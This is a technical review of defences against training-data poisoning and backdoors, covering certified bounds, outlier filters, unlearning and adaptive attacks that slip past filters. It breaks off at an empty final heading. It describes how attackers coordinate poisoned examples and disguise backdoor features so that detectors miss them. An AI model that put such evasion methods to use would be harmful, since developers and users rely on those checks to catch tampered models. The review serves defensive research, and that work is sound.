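# Why defences against data poisoning rarely guarantee how well the trained model performs

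## What poisoning is, and what a guarantee about the trained model could mean

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds, removes or alters some of the training examples without the developer's knowledge, so that the trained model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. The idea dates from the 2000s, when spam filters were a typical target. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, describe a firm that sends a customer masses of junk mail containing a rival's name. The customer's filter learns to treat the name as a sign of spam and discards the rival's real messages. Developers now train models on images and text from the open web, or on whatever their users submit, in quantities too large to check by hand, which gives attackers many more opportunities to poison the data.

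Some defences delete examples that look suspicious, and others change the training procedure so that a handful of bad examples has less effect. Most are empirical defences, meaning that the evidence for them is that they stopped the attacks their designers tested. A smaller number come with a mathematical proof, but the proofs establish different things. Few of them bound how often the trained model will be wrong, which is what a user would ask about first. Distinguishing the proofs requires some notation.

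### Training and test error

A training set $D$ consists of $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, each an input (a photograph, say) with a label ("dog"). A model $f_\theta$ turns inputs into labels. Its parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts, often millions of them in a neural network. A loss function $\ell$ measures how badly the model's output fits the label, and training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. The standard method is gradient descent. It computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the other way:

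$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \frac{\alpha}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B} \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_{\theta^{(t-1)}}(x),\, y\big)$$

Here $B$ is the batch of examples used at step $t$ and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Every example in the batch, including any poisoned one, moves the parameters a little. A poisoned example's effect outlasts the step, because the next gradient depends on the current parameters. We write $M(D)$ for the parameters at the end of training.

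A small loss on the training set is only a means. What the developer wants is a small test error, the probability of a mistake on a new input from the distribution $P$ that the model will meet in use:

$$R(\theta) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[f_\theta(x) \neq y\big]$$

Nobody can compute this exactly, so developers estimate it by counting mistakes on a test set, a collection of labelled examples that they kept out of training.

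### What the attacker may change, and why

The poisoning budget $k$ is the number of training examples that the attacker may insert, delete or alter. Let $T_k(D)$ be the collection of all training sets that the attacker could produce from $D$ within that budget. Its contents depend on the threat model. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) gives separate definitions for attackers who replace examples, flip labels, add examples, remove examples, or both add and remove them. Papers also count changes differently. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) counts insertions and deletions, so altering one example counts as two changes (deleting the old version and inserting the new one), and a guarantee at $k=10$ covers only five altered examples.

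Proofs also differ in how much the attacker may change a single example. Under arbitrary replacement, the new example can be anything. Under bounded changes, it must stay close to the original. For instance, no pixel may change by more than some $\epsilon$, and the label may have to stay the same. Bounded changes fit an attacker who wants the data to look innocent to a human inspector, but a proof that assumes them gives no protection against someone who opens an account and uploads new files. There is more agreement about the attacker's knowledge. Proofs generally assume the attacker can see all the data and the training procedure, because security that relies on secrecy is widely considered poor practice, as Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) remark in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*.

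Attackers also have different goals. In an availability attack, they try to raise the model's overall error until the model is useless. A crude way to do this is to flip many labels between "dog" and "parrot". In a targeted attack, they try to change the output on particular inputs, perhaps one photograph, and leave all other outputs unchanged. In a backdoor attack, they make the model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger. For example, a traffic-sign classifier may read every sign correctly except a stop sign with a yellow sticker, which it classifies as a speed limit sign.

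*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) shows how little the last two kinds disturb ordinary accuracy in undefended networks. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. A targeted attack called Gradient Matching altered 500 of the training photographs, changing any pixel by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels. It succeeded on 45 of 100 chosen target images, and average test accuracy was still 94.95%. A backdoor attack called Sleeper Agent worked on 78.54% of the test images that carried its trigger, with accuracy at 94.42%.

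So a developer with a trustworthy test set can detect a successful availability attack after training by measuring the model's accuracy. Cinà and colleagues likewise point out that a customer who pays someone else to train a model, and checks its accuracy, would reject one ruined by an availability attack. A model poisoned by a targeted or backdoor attack passes that check.

### A maximisation with a training run inside it

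Before any attack has happened, the defender would like to know the worst that could happen. In symbols, this is the largest test error over all the training sets within the attacker's reach:

$$\max_{D' \in T_k(D)} R\big(M(D')\big)$$

The expression looks compact because $M$ hides most of the work. The attacker chooses data, while the error depends on parameters, and the only route from one to the other is training, which is itself an optimisation. Written out, with training as the search for the lowest loss, the problem is

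$$\max_{D' \in T_k(D)} R(\hat\theta) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D'} \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big)$$

In a poisoning attack, the attacker chooses the poisoned data and the learner then trains on it, so each choice the attacker makes leads to a different trained model. Attacks at test time are easier to analyse because the attacker perturbs a single input and the model stays fixed.

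Training a model on every possible poisoned dataset quickly becomes infeasible. If an attacker can only flip labels, and there are 100 training examples with two possible labels, then up to $k=5$ flips give about 79 million possible training sets, each of which needs its own training run. With $k=6$ there are well over a billion. If the attacker can insert arbitrary images, there are far too many possibilities to list. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) solved the nested problem exactly by writing the data changes, every gradient step and the final test as one large system of constraints for an optimisation program. Their model was a single linear layer. On a synthetic dataset of 100 points, an hour of computing was enough to prove that the program had found the worst attack only when fewer than six labels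 were flipped.

Everyone else has to bound the maximum from below or above. Any attack that has been carried out is one member of $T_k(D)$, so it gives a lower bound: the worst case is at least that bad. A guarantee needs an upper bound, a number that no member of $T_k(D)$ can exceed. An upper bound can be true but far too pessimistic, and a bound of 100% is vacuous.

### Five things a defence might prove

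A risk bound answers the defender's question directly. It is a number $b$ with

$$R\big(M(D')\big) \le b \quad \text{for every } D' \in T_k(D)$$

Steinhardt and colleagues computed approximate bounds of this kind on the test loss of linear classifiers trained on data with outliers removed. They had to assume that loss on the clean training data is close to loss on new data, and that removing outliers does little harm to the clean data.

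A pointwise certificate concerns one input $x$ and the prediction the model makes on it:

$$f_{M(D')}(x) = f_{M(D)}(x) \quad \text{for every } D' \in T_k(D)$$

The certified radius of a prediction is the largest $k$ for which a method can prove this. When the attacker replaces examples, distance is symmetric, so if $D'$ is five replacements away from $D$, then $D$ is five away from $D'$. The developer can therefore compute the certificate on data that may already contain poison. If the number of examples the attacker replaced is no larger than the radius, the prediction is the same as clean data would have produced.

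It is also possible to bound the parameters themselves, by finding a set $\Theta$ that contains every parameter vector training could reach:

$$M(D') \in \Theta \quad \text{for every } D' \in T_k(D)$$

In practice $\Theta$ is often a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. The condition holds trivially if $\Theta$ contains all possible parameters, so the result is useful only if $\Theta$ is small.

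A bound on training loss has the form

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \ell\big(f_{M(D')}(x), y\big) \le c \quad \text{for every } D' \in T_k(D)$$

where $S$ is the set of training examples on which the developer measures the loss. It shows that training still succeeds at fitting those examples.

A detection rate, finally, is a property of a filter that flags suspicious examples $z$:

$$\Pr[\text{flag } z \mid z \text{ poisoned}] \ge 1-\beta, \qquad \Pr[\text{flag } z \mid z \text{ clean}] \le \gamma$$

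A filter has to be judged by both its detection rate and its false-alarm rate, since one that flags everything catches all the poison. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024), which traces a model's errors back to the people who supplied the bad data, aims for a high detection rate with few false alarms. According to the paper, this is hard because stealthy attacks need to poison less than 1% of the training set.

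Backdoors call for stricter requirements on predictions. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) counts the attacker as successful on $x$ if any permitted trigger applied to $x$ produces an unsafe output. A risk bound on ordinary inputs does not rule out such an attack, because inputs with the trigger may be so rare in $P$ that they hardly affect the average.

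### Which guarantee implies which

A reachable set is the most powerful of these, if it is small enough. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, state the reason as a theorem about any quantity $J$ that depends on the trained parameters:

$$\max_{D' \in T_k(D)} J\big(M(D')\big) \;\le\; \max_{\theta \in \Theta} J(\theta)$$

This holds because $\Theta$ contains all the parameters that training can reach, and perhaps others. If $J$ is the test error, the right-hand side is a risk bound, and if $J$ is the training loss, it is a bound on the training loss. If all the parameters in $\Theta$ give $x$ the same label, $x$ has a pointwise certificate. The converse is false. When many separately trained models vote on an answer, for example, the majority vote can be safe even if the attacker controls a few of the models completely and their parameters could be anything.

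Risk bounds and pointwise certificates do not imply each other. A risk bound of 5% lets the attacker choose which 5% of inputs go wrong, and the one photograph that a targeted attacker cares about can be among them. In the other direction, certificates for individual inputs give no error rate until somebody knows how many of the certified predictions are right. With $m$ labelled test inputs, though, the two are connected by an inequality that Sosnin and colleagues use in their 2024 paper. Reduced to plain mistakes on a test set, it reads

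$$\max_{D'} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{1}\big[f_{M(D')}(x_i)\neq y_i\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \max_{D'} \mathbb{1}\big[f_{M(D')}(x_i)\neq y_i\big]$$

with both maxima over $T_k(D)$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. On the left the attacker has to commit to one poisoned dataset for the whole test set. On the right the attacker may prepare a fresh one for each input, which can only make things worse for the defender. Showing input by input that mistakes are impossible therefore limits the error under any single attack.

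A bound on training loss implies a bound on test error only with further steps, and Steinhardt and colleagues supply two for their linear models. First, losses are never negative, so if the total loss over clean and poisoned examples is small, the total over the clean ones is also small. Second, with enough data and a suitably constrained model, loss on the clean training examples approximates loss on new inputs. Without the second step, the bound covers only examples the model has already seen. Even for those examples, a low training loss can be a bad sign, because a network that has learned every poisoned label perfectly will have a lower training loss than one that did not learn them.

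Detection rates imply none of the other four. Suppose a filter catches 90% of 500 poisoned examples, so that 50 survive. Yang and colleagues found that the Gradient Matching attack needed only about 8% of its poisons, or 40 in 500, to succeed in a network trained from scratch. All 40 could be among the 50 that the filter missed.

### From an unchanged prediction to certified accuracy

A pointwise certificate guarantees that poisoning cannot change a prediction, but not that the prediction is correct. For example, a classifier that ignores its training data and answers "dog" to everything is useless, yet each of its predictions has an unlimited certified radius because no amount of poison can alter it. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to separate two quantities: the error $\varepsilon$ without any attack, and the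 share $\lambda$ of inputs on which an attacker with budget $k$ could change the prediction. For problems with two classes, the error against an attacker who knows the test input in advance lies between the larger of $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ and their sum $\varepsilon + \lambda$. Since stability alone controls only $\lambda$, this error can still be large when $\varepsilon$ is large.

One might ask for certificates that apply only to correct predictions. Gao and colleagues considered this and kept the other definition, on the ground that a learning algorithm usually cannot be sure which of its predictions are correct. Somebody else has to supply that knowledge, and the usual source is a set of labelled test examples that the attacker has not touched. Writing $r(x_i)$ for the certified radius, certified accuracy at $k$ is

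$$\mathrm{CA}(k) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{1}\big[f_{M(D)}(x_i)=y_i \ \text{ and } \ r(x_i)\ge k\big]$$

Suppose there are 100 such test inputs. The model gets 90 of them right, and 60 are both correct and certified at $k=5$, so certified accuracy at 5 is 60%. Those 60 answers stay right whatever five changes the attacker makes, so the error on this test set cannot exceed 40%. The worst-case error is at least 10%, because the attacker can choose to make no changes and the model already gets 10 inputs wrong.

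The 30 answers that are correct but lack a certificate account for the gap. Some may be safe, but the proof technique is too weak to show it. Others may be vulnerable to five well-chosen changes, but the five changes that flip one answer need not flip another. Levine and Feizi state that their certified accuracy lets the attacker use the whole budget again on each test input. This is the right way to count for targeted attacks, but it is pessimistic for an availability attack, which has to do all its damage with one dataset.

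The 10 wrong answers add nothing to certified accuracy, whether or not they have certificates. Suppose four of them do. No five changes to the training data will correct those four mistakes. The other six are both wrong and uncertified, so the sum $\varepsilon+\lambda$ counts them twice, which makes it looser here than a direct count. Adding the 10 errors to the 36 inputs without a certificate gives 46%, while the direct count gives 40%.

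These results cover only the 100 test inputs. To extend them to new inputs, the developer needs the test set to be a random sample from $P$, independent of the training data. Hoeffding's inequality then shows, with 95% confidence, that the certified accuracy over the whole distribution is at most about 12 percentage points below the measured 60%, so the error under attack is at most roughly 52%. With 10,000 test inputs, the margin shrinks to about 1.2 points. Certificates and clean labelled data together therefore give a risk bound, but the bound is statistical and in this example allows a high error rate.

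### The complaint of 2022

When Yang and colleagues presented their own filter in 2022, they complained that existing defences "do not provide any theoretical guarantee for the performance of the model", citing four works. Levine and Feizi use a voting scheme. Weber and colleagues train many models on randomly perturbed copies of the data and combine them. Abadi and colleagues use differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single example can much affect the probability of any outcome. Geiping and colleagues generate poisons during training and mix them into the batches. The first three works include theorems, and two of the three give certificates against poisoning, so the complaint cannot be right in every sense.

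If a performance guarantee means a risk bound that follows from the theorem alone, the complaint is fair to all four. Levine and Feizi make this distinction themselves, writing that earlier work gave guarantees about average accuracy, while theirs is about individual test inputs. The complaint would be too strong as a statement about the whole field, because Steinhardt and colleagues had published their approximate bounds for linear models five years before. Gao and colleagues had also proved in 2021, without using a test set, that high certified accuracy is attainable in principle. Their theorem holds when the poisoning budget grows more slowly than the training set, and the model class is learnable without an attack and contains a model that makes no errors.

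If a guarantee means a pointwise certificate, the complaint that defences lack guarantees is wrong about Levine and Feizi and about Weber and colleagues, whose papers provide such certificates. Certificates can also limit how badly the trained model performs, though the limit may be weak. Levine and Feizi report that at least half the labelled CIFAR-10 test images are classified correctly and certified against nine insertions or deletions, so an attack of that size cannot push the error on the test images above 50%. The complaint is right about Geiping and colleagues, whose method has no certificate.

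On the remaining three readings, the complaint is correct about all four works but less damaging. None of them encloses the reachable parameters or bounds the training loss under attack, and none offers a detection rate, because none tries to detect anything. Yang and colleagues instead guarantee a bound on the training loss of a network trained after their filter has dropped some of the examples. That is not a risk bound, so if a risk bound is the standard, the same complaint applies to their own method.

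## Defences that filter or repair, and why passing tests bounds nothing

Most defences against poisoning are supported by test results but no theorem. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) groups them by when the developer acts: before training, to clean the data; during training, to limit the effect of bad examples; or afterwards, to inspect and repair the model. In each case the developer has to separate poison from ordinary data without knowing what the attacker did, so each defence relies on an assumption about what poison is like.

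### Removing examples that look out of place

The simplest filters treat poison as an outlier. The reasoning is that an example resembling the clean data would hardly change the model, so an attacker has to submit something unusual. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes the procedure these filters share. The developer scores every training example by how unusual it looks, discards the highest-scoring 5% of each class, and trains on the rest.

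They tested five scores. The L2 filter uses the distance $\|x-\mu_y\|_2$ between an example and the average $\mu_y$ of its class. The slab filter measures distance only along the line joining the two class averages, which is the direction that separates them. The loss filter trains a model on all the data and scores each example by how badly the model fits it. The SVD filter finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data and scores each example by how much of it lies outside them. The nearest-neighbour filter uses the distance to the fifth-closest example. The developer has to compute the averages, directions and neighbours from data that already contains the poison.

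The distance between two photographs' raw pixels is a poor measure of how similar their content is, so filters for deep networks usually work in feature space. The features $h(x)$ of an input $x$ are the values in the network's last hidden layer, which the final layer uses to compute the label. The developer trains a network on the suspect data and then examines the features one class at a time.

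The method called spectral signatures, which Tran and colleagues proposed in 2018, finds the direction $v_c$ along which the features of class $c$ vary most. It scores each example by

$$s(x) = \big(v_c^\top (h(x)-\mu_c)\big)^2$$

where $\mu_c$ is now the average of the class's features. The developer drops the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network. This works if the poison is responsible for much of the variation within its class. Activation clustering, from Chen and colleagues, splits the features of each class into two clusters and discards one if it looks like a separate population, for instance because it is much the smaller. It works if poisoned and clean examples form separate clusters. Deep k-NN, from Peri and colleagues, removes any example whose label disagrees with the labels of its nearest neighbours in feature space, which helps only when the poison lies among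 examples of another class.

### Training against poison, and repairing the model afterwards

Geiping and colleagues' adversarial poisoning method mixes freshly made poisons into the training batches and removes no data. It is meant to make the network less sensitive to poison, assuming a real attacker's examples will resemble the ones the defender made.

Repair starts from a trained model and usually a small set of trusted examples. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on the trusted data and hopes that the backdoor fades. Fine-pruning removes parts of the network that stay inactive on clean inputs, on the assumption that the backdoor depends on them. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes the network assign any image to one class, treats it as the trigger, and trains the network to ignore it. This assumes that the trigger is small and fixed, which isn't true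 of every attack. Unlearning applies when the developer has identified some of the poisoned examples. It aims to produce the model that training without those examples would have produced, using much less computation than retraining.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that even a better defence would need such assumptions. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other photographs then pushed the trained model's predictions towards "cat". A dataset in which some cats wear hats is plausible, so a defence could identify this one as suspicious only with prior knowledge about cats and hats. They also made an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball" by inserting a tennis ball into a photograph, without changing any training data.

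Their own detector comes with a theorem, but the theorem also relies on an assumption: the trigger must be the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning the one for which an additional training example changes the model's output most. They defend this assumption on the grounds that any stronger natural feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's.

### The CIFAR-10 comparison of 2022

Yang and colleagues compared several of these defences on the Gradient Matching attack, with one poisoned version of CIFAR-10 for each of its 100 target images. Some defences were too slow for the standard 200 epochs (passes through the training data), so there was also a 40-epoch setting. Leaving out the paper's own filter, EPIC, the main results were:

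| Defence | Epochs | Attack success | Test accuracy | Time (h:min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 45% | 94.95% | 1:18 |
| Spectral signatures | 200 | 10% | 92.99% | 3:22 |
| Activation clustering | 200 | 11% | 90.88% | 2:33 |
| None | 40 | 25% | 92.48% | 0:15 |
| Deep k-NN | 40 | 21% | 91.86% | 2:25 |
| Spectral signatures | 40 | 17% | 90.13% | 0:40 |
| Activation clustering | 40 | 9% | 84.20% | 0:31 |
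| Adversarial poisoning, weakest setting | 40 | 4% | 91.48% | 1:53 |
| Adversarial poisoning, strongest setting | 40 | 0% | 87.97% | 2:26 |

These results are a useful record of how the defences fared against one strong attack in 2022. Spectral signatures cut the attack's success by more than three quarters and lowered accuracy by about two points. Deep k-NN barely helped. The gap between 10% and 11% is a single target image, so it isn't meaningful. Even the 0% is uncertain, because no successes in 100 random trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 3%.

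The results also depend on the settings. Longer training alone raised the undefended success rate from 25% to 45%. In a further test on 20 datasets, Yang and colleagues raised the limit on the attacker's pixel changes from 8 brightness levels to 16. The attack's success rate against the weakest setting of the adversarial poisoning defence rose from 4% to 35%, although the strongest setting still stopped every attack.

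More trials would narrow the statistical margin, but only for this attack. The comparison used poisoned datasets that the attack's inventors had already published, and these were not designed to get past a particular filter. For each target image, it tried only one of the possible poisoned datasets within the attacker's budget.

The comparison therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst case, and further tests can only raise that bound. Testing gives an upper bound only if it covers every dataset in $T_k(D)$ or if somebody proves that one of the tested datasets is the worst.

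There is also reason to expect the worst case to be much worse than the test result, because the attack's inventors chose their poison to harm an undefended network. Adding a filter changes how training responds to the same data, so the worst dataset for the new procedure is generally a different one.

### Attackers who know about the filter

Koh and colleagues searched for those other datasets. They attacked a linear support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, protected by one of the five filters. The attacker could add poisoned data amounting to 3% of the clean data. The attacker knew the training procedure, the clean data and the test set, but not which filter the developer would use, so the same poisoned data had to get past all five.

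With whichever filter did best, test error rose from 3% to 24% when detecting spam in the Enron emails, and from 12% to 29% when telling praise from criticism in IMDB film reviews. The filters failed because they judge examples one at a time, while the attacker can coordinate the poisoned ones. A poisoned example far from all the clean data still has close neighbours if other poisoned examples are beside it. Poisoned examples can also have a low loss, because the attacker can choose ones that the corrupted model fits well.

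The same kind of attack had almost no effect on a dataset of handwritten 1s and 7s. Steinhardt and colleagues had already used approximate bounds to show that the L2 and slab filters together protect this dataset against small amounts of poison. So filters that are nearly useless on spam can work well on digits. Tests with older attacks would not have revealed this difference, because the filters stopped every older attack that Koh and colleagues tried.

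Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) examined the idea that poisoned and clean examples separate in a deep network's feature space, in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. They tested spectral signatures, activation clustering and two later filters, SCAn and SPECTRE. SCAn checks statistically whether a class is a mixture of two groups, and SPECTRE uses robust estimates of the clean data's spread to make the poison stand out. They ran six existing backdoor attacks against these defences, plus two new ones, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, designed to give poisoned and clean examples similar features.

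The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for the new attacks and two of the older ones: BadNets, which uses a small patch as its trigger, and Blend, which uses a faint overlaid image. Each entry is the attack's success rate after filtering and retraining, followed in brackets by the share of the label-changing poison that the filter removed.

| Filter | BadNets | Blend | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
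|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 89.0% | 76.5% | 97.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 1.3% (98.0%) | 58.6% (53.8%) | 62.0% (13.3%) | 93.1% (10.0%) |
| Activation clustering | 1.1% (100%) | 87.8% (0%) | 76.0% (0%) | 97.5% (0%) |
| SCAn | 1.0% (99.1%) | 87.8% (0%) | 78.2% (0%) | 97.5% (0%) |
| SPECTRE | 0.8% (100%) | 5.7% (96.4%) | 69.0% (6.9%) | 94.8% (0%) |

A developer who tested only on BadNets would conclude that all four filters work. SPECTRE would have passed a much broader test, because it removed at least 96% of the poison in each of the six older attacks and held each one's success rate to 8% or less. But it removed almost none of the poison in the two new attacks. Accuracy on clean images stayed above 91% throughout, so checking it would not have revealed the failure either.

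Qi and colleagues still found some separation between poisoned and clean examples when they fitted a boundary knowing which examples were poisoned. A future filter might be able to use that difference.

### Repair when the developer knows every poisoned example

Unlearning can fail to remove the effects of poison even when the defender knows which examples are poisoned. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods with the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. No method removed the effects of every type of poison, even though the attacks were not designed to resist unlearning.

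In one experiment, an availability attack with 750 poisoned examples lowered a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 81.67%, compared with 89.24% for a model retrained without the poison. Continuing gradient descent on the remaining data recovered most of the loss, raising accuracy to 87.71%. Continuing to train only the last layers left accuracy at 71.20%, lower than before the repair. Gradient ascent, which is meant to reverse the updates that the poison caused, reduced accuracy to chance. The ranking of these methods changed with the attack, and continued gradient descent typically failed against targeted poison.

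Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they checked on linear models. Removing poison requires a larger change to the parameters than removing the same number of random clean examples, so a small computing budget may run out before the change is complete. The required change is also nearly perpendicular to the gradients from clean data, so training on clean data barely moves the parameters in the direction that would undo the attack.

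The same experiments give a second example of a test that makes a defence look better than it is. Researchers often evaluate unlearning by trying to infer from the model whether a given example was in its training set. Most of the eight methods looked successful by that test. But when Pawelczyk and colleagues added known random noise to some training images, the model's gradients still correlated with that noise after unlearning with each of the eight methods.

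The developer will rarely have a complete list of the poisoned examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining from scratch, the gold standard when the list is complete, fails when it is incomplete, because the unidentified poison reintroduces the backdoor. Their unlearning method, which is meant for partial lists, lowered accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the existing method they built on.

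### What evasion costs the attacker

A defender of filters can still argue that the worst case is the wrong standard, because real attackers have limited skill and access. Filters also keep accuracy high. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, a training method that adds noise held attack success to 2%, but its accuracy was 80.71%, compared with 92.99% for spectral signatures, a filter. Developers can also combine filters with ordinary security. Cinà and colleagues recommend restricting who may change the training data, collecting it at varied times and places, and keeping records that let the developer trace and exclude a malicious contributor.

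The best evidence for this reply is that hiding from a defence usually weakens the attack. In Adaptive-Blend, some of the poison exists only to disguise the rest. Without these extra examples, the attack succeeded 89.0% of the time on an undefended network, but SPECTRE cut that to 9.1%. With 150 of them, the attack succeeded 76.5% of the time without a defence and 69.0% after SPECTRE's filtering. With 450, undefended success fell to 56.5%. The disguise also requires more poison, since 150 extra examples double the number the attacker has to plant. Attackers can add more poison to compensate, but Qi and colleagues found that the attacks became noticeably easier to detect at around 1,000 label-changing examples.

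Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) make this trade-off their main argument in *Pick your Poison*. They say researchers underestimate defences by studying detection and repair separately, when an attacker has to survive both. They scored detection on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (always telling a poisoned model from a clean one). On CIFAR-10, the BadNets attack succeeded 69% of the time with 5 poisoned images, and detection scored 0.56. With 20 images, the attack succeeded 99% of the time and detection scored 0.80. More poison also made the backdoor harder to remove.

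Their repair method fine-tunes the model on trusted images while pushing its features away from those of the poisoned version. With trusted data equal to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, it reduced the success rate of all six attacks they tested to 4% or less, while lowering accuracy by at most two percentage points. It reduced the success rate of Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, the attacks that had defeated the feature-space filters, to zero, while fine-pruning with the same data left both at 100%. On ImageNet, the new method needed 2.5% trusted data to do as well.

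This is a real gain for the defender, but it does not bound the worst case. A score of 0.56 is close to guessing, so an attacker content with 69% success would usually escape detection, but would have to rely on the developer not repairing the model as a precaution. Lukas and Kerschbaum also built an adaptive poisoning attack against their own repair. It kept a success rate of at least 35% on both datasets, even when the developer had 5% trusted data, but their detector caught it easily. They found no poisoning attack that was both hard to detect and hard to repair, though a cleverer attack than those they tried could overturn that finding, as Adaptive-Patch overturned SPECTRE's record.

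### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

The broadest recent review, *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), covered 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025. Over 73% of the defences had been evaluated on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, an even easier collection of handwritten digits. Only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet collection. Almost none included tests against an attacker who knows the defence, although Koh and colleagues had called for such tests seven years before the review. Papers also rarely reported running time or memory use, which makes it hard to assess the claim that empirical defences need little of either.

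Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, with 16 defences, five attacks, four network designs and three datasets. How well a defence worked varied greatly with the set-up, and good results on easy datasets did not carry over to harder ones. They consider it nearly impossible at present to rank the published defences fairly, so developers have no agreed best one to adopt.

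Larger models add further difficulties. When Lukas and Kerschbaum applied their repair to CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, fully removing some backdoors lowered its accuracy by up to eight points, although they could still reliably detect that the model was poisoned. Li and colleagues note that when a model takes several kinds of input, a defender can no longer assume which kind the attacker has corrupted. Pawelczyk and colleagues still concluded in a January 2026 revision that unlearning methods are not yet "ready for prime time", and that developers should demand either better evaluations or provable guarantees.

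## Proven bounds on test error for linear and convex models

For linear classifiers, Steinhardt and colleagues found a way in 2017 to bound the damage from every attack within a budget at once. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sign of the total, $\langle\theta,x\rangle$, decides between two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Training minimises the hinge loss:

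$$\ell(\theta;x,y)=\max\big(0,\;1-y\langle\theta,x\rangle\big)$$

Every mistake has a hinge loss of at least 1, so if the average loss on new inputs is 0.07, the model gets at most 7% of them wrong. The hinge loss is also convex in $\theta$, meaning its graph never bends downwards, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

### From test loss to a game

The developer starts with $n$ clean examples $D_c$, and the attacker adds $\varepsilon n$ poisoned ones, $D_p$. With $\varepsilon=0.03$, there are 3 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. A filter then deletes everything outside an admissible set $F$. Steinhardt and colleagues combined the L2 and slab filters. They first assumed that an oracle tells the developer the true class averages, so the attacker cannot influence $F$. Real developers don't know these averages, but if an attack succeeds against this filter, weaker filters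 are unlikely to stop it.

Write $L(\theta;S)$ for the total loss on a set $S$, and $\hat\theta$ for the trained model. The derivation begins with the worst-case test loss, replaces it by the average loss on the clean training data, and adds the loss on the poisoned examples that survived the filter, which can only raise the total. Finally, it treats the filter as if it deleted no clean examples. Training then minimises exactly the sum in question, so the model's loss is the minimum over $\theta$:

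$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{D_p}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat\theta;x,y)\big] &\approx \max_{D_p}\ \tfrac1n L(\hat\theta;D_c)\\
&\le \max_{D_p}\ \tfrac1n L\big(\hat\theta;D_c\cup(D_p\cap F)\big)\\
&\approx \max_{D_p\subseteq F}\ \min_{\|\theta\|\le\rho}\ \tfrac1n L(\theta;D_c\cup D_p)\;=\;W
\end{aligned}$$

The limit $\rho$ on the size of the parameters restrains overfitting.

Adding the poison's own loss removes the main difficulty of the original problem, where the attacker tries to raise the loss on clean data while training lowers the loss on all the data. In $W$, the attacker tries to raise the same quantity that training lowers, as in a zero-sum game.

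In such a game it is an advantage to move second. The learner moves second in $W$, choosing $\theta$ after the poison is in place. Letting the attacker see $\theta$ first can only increase the loss, so swapping the minimum and the maximum gives an upper bound. Once $\theta$ is fixed, each poisoned example adds its own loss independently of the others, and the attacker's best choice is to submit the single worst admissible example $\varepsilon n$ times:

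$$W\;\le\;\min_{\|\theta\|\le\rho} U(\theta),\qquad U(\theta)=\tfrac1n L(\theta;D_c)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

Computing the bound now requires searching for only one point instead of searching over all poisoned datasets. Any permitted $\theta$ gives a valid bound. For example, if some $\theta$ has a clean loss of 0.04, and no admissible example has a loss above 0.1 at that $\theta$, then with 30% poison $W$ is at most $0.04+0.3\times0.1=0.07$.

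### An algorithm that produces a bound and an attack

Steinhardt and colleagues search for a good $\theta$ by starting at zero and updating it for $\varepsilon n$ rounds. In each round, they find the admissible example with the highest loss under the current $\theta$, record $U(\theta)$, and take a gradient step to lower the clean loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the loss on that example. The smallest recorded value, $U^*$, is the upper bound.

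The examples collected along the way form a poisoned dataset of exactly the permitted size. Training on the clean data together with this poison gives a lower bound on $W$. The distance between the two bounds is at most

$$\frac{\mathrm{Regret}(\varepsilon n)}{\varepsilon n}$$

where regret is the extra loss that the loop accumulates compared with the best single $\theta$ chosen in hindsight. For this algorithm, the average regret shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon n}$, so with enough data the attack nearly matches the bound. Without convexity, this argument fails.

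### The numbers

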